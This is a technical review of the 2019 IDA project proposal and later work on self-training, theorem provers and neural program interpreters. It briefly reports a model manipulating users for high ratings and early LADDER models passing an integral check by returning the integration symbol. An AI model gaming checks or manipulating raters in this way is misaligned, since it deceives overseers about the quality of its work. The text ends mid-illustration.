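# Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification: the 2019 proposal and what followed

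## What IDA is and what the 2019 document set out to test

Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA) is a method for training machine learning models on tasks that people can neither do well nor grade reliably. A model first solves a hard task by splitting it into easier ones that it can already do. It then trains on the resulting answers until it can give them directly, and the cycle repeats on harder tasks. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, introduced the idea as a way to build very capable AI systems that still do what people want.

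*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller), published on 3 July 2019, explains IDA and proposes three projects for testing it: one on high-school mathematics, one on the internal steps of computer programs, and one on using more computation where a problem needs it. Owain Evans worked at the University of Oxford, William Saunders at the University of Toronto, and Andreas Stuhlmüller at Ought, a research organisation he had founded, which was running its own experiments on dividing up reasoning among people. They wrote that they were not working on the projects themselves but wanted collaborators.

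They acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Evans held a grant from the institute's second round. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced it as one of ten grants that drew on money from Elon Musk. It was worth $225,000, and Evans's curriculum vitae (Evans, 2020) lists Stuhlmüller as joint holder. It funded work on factored cognition, in which complex thinking is split into many small pieces, each done by a person or model with little context. According to the abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), nobody could yet test directly whether IDA would produce capable and aligned systems from advanced machine learning, so the project would study the question indirectly, using people in place of the AI. The 2019 document is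 instead about what researchers could already test with the machine learning of the day.

*Machine Learning Projects on IDA* (2019), a forum post summarising the document, warned that the project descriptions were "high-level", so anyone who took one on would still have to choose the objective, dataset and model. Two readers asked for a follow-up if anyone tried a project or decided against it. In October 2019 a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, recommended the document as a starting point for a first research project and called its explanation of IDA one of the clearest available.

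### The problem and the training scheme

Every machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But people are poor judges of which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and evidence from the finished system might take ten years to arrive. In such cases, developers usually settle for a proxy they can measure, which a capable model may optimise too well. For example, a model rewarded for satisfying users may learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

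OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that IDA requires only that people can do very small instances of a task, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and can identify the parts of a larger task. For example, someone who could not secure a whole computer network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact.

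Evans and colleagues divide tasks into classes T0, T1, T2, ..., TN, each harder for humans than the one before. The training data contain correct answers only for T0, and human demonstrations of how to split a task in Tn into finitely many tasks in Tn−1 and combine the results. A model M learns as follows.

1. M trains on the answers to T0. This is the base case, as in a recursive algorithm.
2. M trains to imitate the demonstrations of splitting and combining. This is the recursive step.
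3. Amplification: M takes tasks from T1, splits each into T0 tasks, answers those with one call apiece, and combines the answers.
4. Distillation: M trains on the answers from step 3 until it can solve T1 tasks in a single call.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat for T2, T3 and so on. No human supplies answers above T0. In practice the stages would overlap, with M still learning to split harder tasks while it distils easier ones.

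IDA had a working precedent in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes how AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor learned. A network predicts which move the program will choose and which player will win. The program uses both predictions in 1,600 steps of tree search, which finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network is then trained to predict the move the search chose. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. In IDA's terms, the search is amplification and the training is distillation.

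IDA replaces AlphaZero's fixed game simulator with a learned model of human reasoning steps. The rules of Go determine a winner even if both sides move at random, so they always provide a true training signal, whereas IDA's only standard for a good answer is how people split questions and combine the replies. Christiano conceded in the discussion under his post that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded for this reason and more likely to be stable, and this concern partly motivated the experiments of 2018. He accepted the risk because, he argued, letting a well-meaning system think for longer might keep it aligned, while tree search towards some simple goal in the real world would not. One reader replied that distillation looked like the hardest part to make safe, since an arbitrary round of supervised learning doesn't guarantee that a system stays aligned.

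The 2019 projects would measure how well IDA learns but not whether what it learns is safe, so they do not address that dispute. Evans and colleagues thought IDA would probably have to handle sophisticated reasoning in natural language before it could help with alignment, and they knew of no published research aimed at such tasks.

### A worked example: 384 × 19

To build intuition, Evans and colleagues describe how IDA might teach a network to multiply, though nobody had implemented the example. M can already add large integers. Its base case consists of single-digit products and multiplication by 10, and from demonstrations it learns to split a harder product with the ordinary rules of algebra. The top of the tree for 384 × 19 looks like this:

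```
384 × 19
    300 × 19
        300 × 10 = 3,000
        300 × 9  = 2,700      sum: 5,700
    84 × 19
        80 × 19  = 1,520
        4 × 19   =    76      sum: 1,596
                              total: 7,296
```

Some of these lines need further splitting. For instance, 80 × 19 becomes 80 × 10 and 80 × 9. Once all the splitting is done, the answer is the sum of six partial products: 3,000, 2,700, 800, 720, 40 and 36.

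IDA breaks a question down only one level at a time. If earlier rounds have trained M to answer 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 directly, amplification answers 384 × 19 in four calls: one to propose the split, two to compute 5,700 and 1,596, and one to add them. The question and its answer, 7,296, go into the training data. If distillation works, M can later answer 384 × 19 in one call, and amplification can use products of this size to compute larger ones such as 79,332 × 2,927.

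Long multiplication produces at most as many partial products as the number of digits in one factor times the number in the other, so 79,332 × 2,927 needs only 20. Other decompositions grow much faster. If every task splits in two and the base case is 30 levels down, answering one question by full recursion takes more than a billion base-case calls. IDA avoids this recursion because M answers the first-level subtasks directly.

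They can stand in for it only if M can learn them. "Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification" acknowledges that a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even from correct answers. IDA makes this harder because M learns from its own answers. If M gives 84 × 19 as 1,586 instead of 1,596, the total comes to 7,286, and M then trains on that wrong total. A larger network would not always solve the problem, because no model can in general compress an exponential tree of calls into a single call.

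Evans and colleagues answer that AlphaZero's network falls short of perfect chess or Go but still plays impressively by human standards, and plays even better when it can search. So a good approximation may be enough. That seems right for games, but the comparison is weaker for tasks that have no final score to show when an approximation is bad.

IDA depends on people being able to split every task in Tn into tasks in Tn−1, which *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls a strong assumption. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) gives the usual reasons for doubt: some thinking seems to require one person to hold a large body of context in mind, or a sudden insight that nobody can break into steps. A possible reply is that people inside the tree may use a heuristic because it works, even if they can't justify it. Shah left the question open.

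### The 2018 experiments

When Evans and colleagues wrote their 2019 proposal, only Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had implemented IDA with machine learning. All three proposed projects start from the paper by Christiano and colleagues, which applies IDA to five toy problems from computer science. Each problem has a known solution that the experimenters pretended not to have.

The learner, X, was a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. It received a set of facts, such as the connections in a graph, and answered questions about them. A hard-coded program, H, took the place of a human, splitting each question and combining the answers. Human time would be scarce in a real application, so the experimenters used H as little as they could and trained a second network to imitate it, which then did most of the splitting. X answered the sub-questions, except for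 a few primitive ones, such as whether there is an edge from one point to another, which the system immediately answered correctly.

X began by answering at random. It first learned to answer the questions that H could answer without help, then those one level above, and so on. Problem size rose in steps from 8 to 64, with an increase each time X reached 85% accuracy on its current training data.

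| Task | What the model must find | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an element lands after a permutation acts on it k times | Apply half as many steps, twice over, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a chain of definitions | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all bit strings that match a pattern | Set the first wildcard to 0, then to 1, and add | 10,000 |
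| Union find | The label on the group of connected points that contains a given point | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a directed graph | Find the first point on the path and measure from there | 24,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared IDA with ordinary supervised learning from correct answers. IDA came close to the same accuracy, with at worst a modest slowdown. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while IDA needed at most tens of thousands of decompositions. IDA used about twice as much computation per question because it had to produce its own training answers, each of which took 3 to 10 calls to both networks. OpenAI stated that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

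Accuracy fell slightly from level to level. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and the amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level below, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once. On these tasks, the losses stayed small enough for the method to work.

How far does the result carry? Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications:

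- A program did the splitting, so the experiments shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions they would produce.
- Every task had a correct answer that a computer could check, which made evaluation cheap but is exactly what the intended applications lack.
- X learned by copying answers. In many important applications the authors would expect to learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X against that.
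- The training questions already covered every sub-question that H would ask. A designer working on a real task would have to arrange this.

The first of these matters most for the main saving in data. Each version of H follows a short, regular rule, which a network can learn from a few thousand examples. The authors expected realistic tasks to need many more. They still thought the general pattern would hold, reasoning that splitting a task with a capable assistant available is easier than solving it alone.

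### How the 2019 projects go further

Evans and colleagues describe the ultimate goal for IDA as solving problems that no other method can solve, but their projects mainly aim to extend the 2018 work in more modest directions.

One difference is that the 2019 projects would train a single model to perform many kinds of decomposition, including some whose parts look quite unlike the original question. Christiano and colleagues trained a new model for each of the five tasks, and its decompositions mostly turned a problem into smaller versions of itself, such as finding a shorter path.

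The projects would also test extrapolation, or performance on problems larger or harder than any in the training data. The 2018 test problems ranged in size from 8 to 64, as did the training curriculum, so the results give little evidence about performance beyond that range. The projects on mathematics and on computer programs could draw on earlier research that had tested generalisation directly. Another project looks at general ways to improve adaptive computation, including calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

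The last change Evans and colleagues suggest is to use amplification at test time as well as in training. A model could then split a hard question and use several calls to answer it, much as AlphaZero searches during a competitive match. In the 2018 experiments, amplification served only to produce training data, and the aim was for the distilled model to match a supervised model with fewer labels. With amplification at test time, the aim could be to score higher than the supervised model.

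## Project 1: high-school mathematics by decomposition

A school mathematics problem often splits into parts that a student can solve one at a time, without looking at the rest. Evans and colleagues take the function f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, where g(y) = y − 2, and ask for its derivative at x = 1. They break the question into three sub-problems:

1. Write f as a polynomial in standard form. The answer is 3x³ + x² − 2x.
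2. Differentiate that polynomial. The answer is 9x² + 2x − 2.
3. Evaluate the derivative at x = 1. The answer is 9.

Whoever does the differentiation can ignore g, and the evaluation needs no calculus. Writing out the polynomial can be split further into substituting g and expanding the result. Writing out the polynomial, differentiating and evaluating require different skills, which was not true of the parts in most of the 2018 experiments' splits.

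The project would train a model to solve high-school mathematics problems using IDA, starting from a small set with correct answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a student working through a textbook with no solutions at the back.

### Which problems, and who splits them

The proposal considers four kinds of mathematics:

- theorems in a formal language, where a computer can check every step of a proof;
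- high-school algebra, in a mix of ordinary language and notation;
- word problems, such as those in the GMAT and GRE admissions tests, which a solver must first translate into mathematics;
- advanced problems, from olympiads and from university courses built around proofs.

Evans and colleagues chose high-school algebra for their own plan, though they also encouraged work on formal theorems. Many formal theorems have a natural decomposition, because a program can search through possible proof steps much as a chess program searches through moves. Problems in natural language often have no obvious decomposition, which makes them more like questions in science, philosophy and everyday reasoning.

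Human experts are the more general source of decompositions, since they can also decompose problems outside mathematics. But Evans and colleagues doubted that the way people usually solve problems would give the most useful decompositions. Researchers would have to find out which kinds help, then train experts to produce them.

The decompositions could instead come from an algorithm, probably in the style of classical AI. If the algorithm is efficient, as long multiplication is, a network trained on its steps is unlikely to beat it, and the experiment is useful only for studying IDA. If the algorithm is correct but too slow for anything except small problems, IDA might distil it into a much faster network and achieve a new best result. For advanced mathematics in ordinary language, though, it was unclear what even a slow algorithm would look like. The proposal therefore suggests starting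 on school problems with an algorithm's decompositions and adding human ones later.

### The dataset and its baseline

The school problems come from a dataset that DeepMind researchers had released a few months earlier with *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019). They based it on a national school curriculum up to age 16, left out geometry, and added topics that test algebraic reasoning. A program generates the questions, with 2 million for training in each of 56 modules. It usually picks the answer first and works backwards to a question. It can also chain modules, so that the result of one becomes an input to the next.

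One chained question is: "Let j = -5 - 28. Is j/6*(-14) a composite number?" Since j is −33, the expression equals 77, which is 7 × 11, so the answer is "True". The program built the question out of simpler ones, so Evans and colleagues suggested running it in reverse to decompose the question. They warned that the resulting splits might be too coarse or too fine for IDA.

The dataset has two sets of test questions. Interpolation questions match the training questions in type and difficulty, while extrapolation questions have larger numbers, more numbers or more chained steps. An answer is marked correct only if it matches the expected one character for character. The best model that Saxton and colleagues trained, a Transformer with 30 million parameters, scored 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation.

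The Transformer's mistakes suggest that decomposition could help. It scored 90% or more when a question only added and subtracted, or only multiplied and divided. Its score fell to about 50% when a question mixed all four operations with brackets, which requires working out intermediate values. The models also failed completely at adding more numbers than they had seen in training. Asked for the sum of seven ones, the Transformer answered 6. Saxton and colleagues concluded that it had learned shallow tricks rather than algebra. On 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds, it got 14 right, equivalent to an E grade.

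### The proposed comparisons

Evans and colleagues would compare IDA with three baselines:

- **Plain supervised learning:** the model learns to map questions straight to answers, as in the original experiments on the dataset.
- **Decomposition as an auxiliary objective:** the model trains on the same decompositions as IDA and learns to write one out along with the answer, but never makes separate calls to solve the parts. This would help to show whether any advantage of IDA comes from the extra calls or just from richer training data.
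- **A symbolic solver:** the model translates the question into input for a program such as SymPy, which does the mathematics.

The main questions are whether IDA with few labelled examples can rival supervised learning with many, and whether amplification at test time beats a single call to the model, especially on problems larger than those in training. The project would also measure how robust the amplified model is to noisy training data and its own approximation errors, and compare decomposition strategies, some of which might improve robustness.

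Hu and Yu (2020), in *Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library*, tested something close to the symbolic-solver baseline on the same dataset, though they did not cite the proposal. Their network learned to write short programs made of SymPy operations. They had no examples of such programs, so they generated candidates by search and kept those whose output matched the known answer. For chained questions, they split the text into its component questions and searched for a program for each. The search found programs for 42% of the questions it was run on. When the network's program failed to run, the system gave a direct answer instead.

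The best version scored 88.5% on interpolation and 77.3% on extrapolation, compared with 79.8% and 52.0% for the same kind of network without programs. Evans and colleagues had hoped amplification would produce this kind of gain on extrapolation. But Hu and Yu used exact software to solve the sub-tasks and needed correct answers to find their programs, so their result is weak evidence about how a model would perform if it had to rely on its own answers.

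### Addition from a model's own answers

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, tried that harder case on a simpler task, addition. They gave a 582-million-parameter language model correct answers for numbers of up to six digits, then trained it only on answers it had produced itself. Their method, SECToR, alternates amplification and distillation much as IDA does.

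The model learned a fast and a slow way to add. In fast addition, it wrote the whole answer at once. In slow addition, it performed one step of the school method: it added the last two digits, recorded the result, and stated the shorter sum that remained, including any carry. After training on up to six digits, the model could perform the slow step on seven-digit numbers almost perfectly, while its fast answers at that length were poor. It could therefore use slow steps to work out seven-digit sums, train to answer them fast, and then move on to eight digits.

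The risk is what Zhang and Parkes call error avalanching. A few wrong answers enter the training data, the next model makes more mistakes because of them, and those mistakes enter the next round's data. They say this made earlier attempts at self-training in language models stall within a few rounds, and they used two checks to slow it.

One is a procedure called simplify-then-guess. To add eight-digit numbers, the model takes one slow step, then guesses the rest by fast addition of the remaining seven-digit numbers. It takes another slow step and guesses again from six digits, repeating this until it has five guesses, and uses the most common one as its answer. A mistake in the fourth slow step cannot affect the first three guesses, but it would ruin an answer that depended on a single chain of steps.

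In the other check, the model solves a + b and b + a separately, and SECToR discards the pair if the answers differ.

Self-training lasted for 22 rounds, from 7 digits to 28, and broke down at 29. Before moving on to longer numbers, the model had to reach 100% accuracy with slow steps and at least 75% with fast addition on test problems. Accumulated errors eventually stopped it from reaching those levels. Both checks detect only disagreement, so they miss a mistake that the model makes every time. The final model could add numbers of up to 29 digits in a single call with at least 98% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32, and zero from 35 onwards. Zhang and Parkes thought a larger model or a stronger check might have kept the process going.

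For addition, correct answers to sums of a few digits were enough for progress on longer sums, and splitting a problem extrapolated better than answering it directly. School algebra is less regular than addition, where each step leaves a shorter sum and a script could write out perfect demonstrations of that step. Zhang and Parkes present their method as modeled on AlphaZero and cite neither the 2019 proposal nor the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

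### Self-training without an explicit split

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) got further with a simpler method. Their model, a Transformer with only 14 million parameters, first trained on correct answers to problems up to a certain size. It then answered problems slightly larger than any it had seen, trained on those answers, and repeated the process. This resembles IDA's distillation and gradual increase in difficulty, but it omits the slow step of amplification through separate calls. The method works only if the model already gets most of the slightly harder problems right.

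| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Size reached by self-training | Filter on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with the digits in reverse order | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | More than 120 characters | None |
| Addition in the usual order | 10 digits | 70 digits, with accuracy above 98% | Length |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 10 by 10 digits | Length and majority vote |
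| Shortest path in a maze | 9 hops | 30 hops | Majority vote |

Reverse addition is easier because the model starts with the units digit, so each new digit depends on only a small part of the input. Self-training without a filter failed on ordinary addition, multiplication and mazes because errors built up.

The filters work without access to the correct answers. The length filter removes answers that are much shorter than the longest in their batch, because the model often made mistakes by dropping digits or skipping steps. For the majority vote, Lee and colleagues trained several models from different random starting points and kept the answers on which at least four of five agreed, or all three for mazes. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, individual models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. In the mazes, voting did about as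 well as a program that checked whether each path was legal and ended in the right place.

Decomposition still mattered for multiplication. The model split each problem within one long answer instead of over several calls, writing out partial products and running totals before the final answer. Lee and colleagues report that without these steps it extrapolated too poorly for self-training to work.

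Lee and colleagues also studied error avalanching directly, by adding mistakes to the training data for reverse addition. The model tolerated errors up to a threshold, beyond which its accuracy on longer sums collapsed. It tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits, did more harm than random numbers of the right length. The model tended to memorise individual wrong answers instead of correcting them, but it could still progress to longer sums if there were not too many wrong answers. The paper discusses SECToR as closely related work but does not cite the IDA papers.

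### An unfinished study of overseer failures

In IDA, errors can also come from the overseer, the person or program that splits the questions and combines the answers. In 2019, Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, set out to study how these errors would affect the system that Christiano and colleagues had built. Christiano funded the work, and Saunders, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal, supplied his version of the code. The study bears on the proposal's question about robustness, though it was not an attempt at Project 1.

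In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Möhn planned to convert the system from supervised to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail, and measure when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate. He wanted to know whether IDA would need a separate mechanism to keep it reliable.

He got as far as experiments with a tiny model on easy tasks. Most of them either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. He was encouraged by one result, in which the trained model became more reliable than the amplified system it was learning from. In the original experiments, the trained model had always been less accurate. Perhaps a network that fits many examples smooths out occasional random errors, which would be consistent with the later finding that random errors do less harm than systematic ones. The result is weak evidence, though, because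 the model was tiny and the tasks were easy.

Möhn never finished the planned paper. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, 2020), he says Christiano's funding covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and that two other funds then rejected his applications.

### Harder mathematics with a computer to check it

Work on harder mathematics has usually avoided IDA's central difficulty by choosing problems whose answers a computer can check. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) did this with integrals. For each hard integral, a language model wrote a tree of variants, up to three levels deep, that were meant to be easier. The model being trained attempted the variants, a program compared its answers with numerical integration at five random points, and reinforcement learning rewarded the correct ones. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 1% to 82% on undergraduate integrals.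 A model with 7 billion parameters scored 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, and 90% when it also practised on variants of each test question before answering.

Simonds and Yoshiyama call this recursive decomposition, but the variants are practice exercises rather than parts of the original problem, and the method never combines their answers. The variants are also not always easier. One example in the paper starts from the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), which simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), a textbook case. The first "easier" variant, x²/(x⁴ + 1), is considerably harder. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that harder variants were common, and in one set of experiments about 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable. With an outside check, a bad variant wastes computation but does not put a wrong answer into the training data. However, early models could pass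 the check by returning the integration symbol, until the researchers added filters.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, came closer to IDA, using the formal theorems that the 2019 proposal had left to others. Their system writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They produced its initial training data for step-by-step reasoning as follows:

1. A large general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, sketched a proof as a series of intermediate claims and left out the details.
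2. A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, tried to prove each claim, with the earlier claims as premises.
3. If it proved them all, the researchers joined the pieces into a complete proof. They kept those for theorems that the smaller model had failed to prove in one go.
4. The prover trained on these proofs, together with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about how to split the problem.

In IDA's terms, the first three steps are amplification and the fourth is distillation. These steps yielded only hundreds of examples, and Ren and colleagues then trained the prover further with reinforcement learning, rewarding each proof that Lean accepted. The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, proved 88.9% of the test theorems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and school mathematics, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. It solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate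 competition.

Nobody had to demonstrate how to split these theorems, because DeepSeek-V3 could already do it when prompted. Lean also rejects any false proof, so errors cannot compound as they did in SECToR. However, the method works only where a computer can check the result.

Several newer provers split theorems at inference time. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) reports a score of 90.4% on MiniF2F without decomposition and a significant improvement with it. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) prompts a language model to divide a theorem into smaller lemmas, with suggestions such as proving the base case and the inductive step separately. The system in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) first tries to prove a theorem whole, then divides it into subgoals, and divides a subgoal again only if it is still too hard.

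*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) used existing language models without additional training. It gave them three roles (planning a proof, checking the plan and writing the Lean code) in a loop that revises the plan itself. The system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and 10 of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. This is close to the amplification at test time that Evans and colleagues proposed, but without distillation, so the underlying model does not improve as it proves theorems.

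## Projects 2 and 3: program traces and adaptive computation

In Project 1, researchers would have to find good ways to split each problem. Computer programs are already decomposed, because each procedure calls smaller procedures, down to the primitive operations of the language. Project 2 would train a model on these decompositions. Project 3 is about when a model should answer directly and when it should use more computation to split the problem.

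### Neural program interpretation

Neural program interpretation (NPI) trains a network to reproduce a program's internal steps as well as its outputs. The training data are execution traces, which list the procedures the program called, in order, with their arguments.

In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network to do grade-school addition this way. The network works on a grid with one row each for the two numbers, the carried digits and the answer. Each row has a pointer, and the network receives only the four digits under the pointers as input. At every step it outputs the next procedure to call, the arguments for that procedure, and whether to return control to the current procedure's caller. To add 96 and 125, the main procedure calls a smaller one that adds 6 and 5, writes 1 and carries 1. Another procedure then moves all the pointers one column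 left, and the cycle repeats.

The network learned to sort lists of 20 numbers almost perfectly from only eight of these detailed traces, while a standard sequence model needed more than 250 examples. After training on lists of up to 20 numbers, it could sort lists of up to about 60. On longer lists, its pointers took the wrong number of steps as they swept across the list.

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) removed this limit by changing only the traces. In the original version, a procedure looped more times for a longer list, and the network's internal memory carried over from one loop to the next. Cai and colleagues rewrote the procedures to call themselves. The memory resets at each call, so the network only has to handle a short run of steps, however long the list is.

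They trained both versions of bubble sort on 100 traces of lists with at most two numbers. The original version sorted 6.7% of three-number lists correctly. The recursive version sorted every list they tried, up to 90 numbers long. For quicksort, four traces of five-number lists were enough for the recursive version to sort every test list, up to 70 numbers long. The original version's accuracy dropped to 20% by length 22.

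Recursion also let Cai and colleagues prove that some of their networks would work on inputs of any length. A short call can encounter only a limited number of situations, so the researchers could test them all. They did this for addition, quicksort, topological sort and a variant of bubble sort. They acknowledged that the method would not work for inputs such as handwritten digits or speech, which have too many possible situations to list.

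These networks solve a large problem through many small calls and always run every call, so in IDA's terms they perform amplification but not distillation.

### What Project 2 would add

Evans and colleagues propose distilling programs as one research direction. A network would train on a program's steps until it could replace an elaborate computation with a single call. Researchers could also combine the network with the exact program, as AlphaZero combines its network with search.

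The other direction is to reproduce the NPI results in a framework that could also learn from human decompositions in ordinary language. Most NPI systems could not do this because they used specially built environments and architectures.

The proposal leaves three choices open. The first is which programs to learn. Arithmetic and sorting would allow comparison with earlier work, but the lessons might not carry over to other uses of IDA, so Evans and colleagues also suggest programs that work with databases, text or images. They think purely functional programs suit IDA better than imperative ones, presumably because a pure function's result depends only on its arguments, so a model can compute it without knowing the state of the rest of the program.

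Researchers would also have to decide which operations to build in. NPI networks start with commands, such as moving a pointer, that make algorithms using them easier to learn. Ideally, IDA would learn such operations from examples, since researchers may not know in advance which ones human decompositions will need.

Finally, they would need a measure of success. Some NPI research aimed for perfect performance on narrow tasks. For IDA, it might matter more that a model usually works on much larger inputs, is robust to unfamiliar ones, or learns many algorithms in one network.

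Evans and colleagues did not expect a neural interpreter to beat the program it imitates, because the interpreter adds a lot of overhead. They also warned that simpler methods, such as random forests, might predict a program's next step better than a neural network could.

"Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification" predicts that distillation will be hard, because a network that compresses a complicated algorithm into one call will probably make approximation errors. These errors are usually larger on inputs unlike the training data, and they would cause trouble both in training and at test time. Part of the project would be to find out which programs distil well and in what order to introduce harder problems during training.

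### Later models trained on execution steps

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write out intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. For Python programs, the steps were the lines executed and the values of the variables after each line. On simple synthetic programs, a model with 137 billion parameters predicted the output correctly 41.5% of the time with a scratchpad and 20% without.

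On programs written by people, the scratchpad model needed more training data to outperform the model that answered directly. With 374 training problems, the scratchpad model solved 5% of the test tasks, while the direct model solved 10%. The researchers then added 17,000 programs that a model had written, and ran them to get correct traces. The scratchpad model improved to 17%, while the direct model fell to 5%. Adding more traces and single-line examples raised the scratchpad model's score to 27%.

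In a smaller experiment relevant to distillation, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned long addition with a scratchpad and trained them to give the sum directly. They found no significant benefit from the scratchpad training. This is only weak evidence against Project 2, because the experiment covered one task and, unlike IDA, did not use the slow method to produce new training answers.

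A scratchpad has to fit within the length of text a model can handle. *Recursion of Thought* (Lee and Kim, 2023) avoids this limit by solving sub-problems in separate calls. To compute 408 + 351, the model first writes the sub-problem 8 + 1 and then a marker that opens a new call containing only that sub-problem. The answer, 9, replaces the marker. The model does the same for 40 + 35, which it splits again, and then writes 759.

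A small version of GPT-3 trained this way got 99.4% of 16-digit multiplications right, compared with 9.8% when it answered directly. A Transformer with only 536,000 parameters reached 99.9% on 32-digit multiplication. Lee and Kim evaluated each distinct sub-problem only once and reused the answer. Without this reuse, finding the longest common subsequence of two 32-digit sequences would take more than 10¹⁸ tokens (the units of text a model processes). Reusing answers is therefore an alternative to distillation for avoiding an exponential tree of calls, but only if the same sub-problems recur.

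However, a model trained on 8-digit multiplication could not multiply 16-digit numbers. Lee and Kim attribute this to a limitation of Transformers. Another likely reason is that their models had to read and copy whole numbers, while an NPI network receives only the digits under its pointers, so a column in a 5,000-digit sum looks like one in a three-digit sum. GPT-3's most common mistake, repeating a digit the wrong number of times, is consistent with this. If this explanation is right, the built-in operations that Evans and colleagues hoped to do without helped NPI generalise so well.

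Lee and Kim cite both NPI papers but not the 2019 proposal. Their method comes close to Project 2's second direction, since a general language model does the decomposition in text. But they trained the model on correct steps produced by an algorithm, and they never distilled the results.

Meta has since trained on traces at a much larger scale. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters whose training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. In a comparison of smaller models, adding traces raised accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real software problems the models fixed stayed at about 18%.

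In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained Code World Model further to skip steps. A debugger lets programmers pause a program and inspect it. They can step into a function to see each line run, or step over it to see only the result. The new model learned to predict what a debugger would show after either command, or after a jump to the end of a function. Stepping over a function resembles giving a distilled answer, while stepping into it resembles splitting the problem.

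The table compares ways of predicting what a Python function will return, using the benchmark CruxEval.

| Model | How it answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | One jump to the result, in the trace format | 58.1% |
| Code World Model | Directly, after a few examples | 66.6% |
| Neural debugger | One jump to the result | 77.9% |
| Code World Model | Full trace, line by line | 87.7% |
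| Code World Model | Reasoning in words | 94.3% |

Training on jumps closed about two-thirds of the gap between a single jump and a full trace. Beck and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the model skipped more of the program, and fell faster for a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters. Most mistakes were in the values of variables rather than in which line came next. These findings fit the expectation that distilling a long computation would introduce approximation errors. But the correct results came from running real programs, so the experiments don't show what happens when a model distils its own answers over many rounds.

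### Project 3: choosing between fast and slow

A single call to the distilled model is fast but may be wrong, while amplification is slower but should become more reliable as it makes more calls. Adaptive computation means using the slower method where it will help most.

Evans and colleagues noted that many machine learning systems in 2019 could take months to train but had to answer in a fraction of a second. They thought this might change as models were used for mathematics, science and business strategy, where people often think for a long time.

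During training, adaptive computation could save effort by skipping amplification on problems that the distilled model already answers perfectly. At test time, a system with a fixed budget could use more of it on harder problems. It could also choose which sub-problems to break down first and how far to break them down.

The simplest version runs the fast process on every problem, then decides whether to run the slow one too, with up to *n* calls to the same network. The problem statement sets a price for the extra computation. A slow run is worthwhile if

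*chance that the slow answer is right − chance that the fast answer is right > price of the slow run.*

Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to make this decision. A system could learn the decision end to end, by running both processes on every training problem and learning when the slow one is worth using. Or it could rely on the fast model's confidence, provided the model is well calibrated.

### An illustration with invented numbers

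Suppose a system is given 100 problems and can use a fast or a slow process on each. On the 70 easy problems, both processes are right 98% of the time. On the 30 hard ones, the fast process is right 50% of the time and the slow process 90%. Each slow run subtracts a tenth of a correct answer from the system's score.

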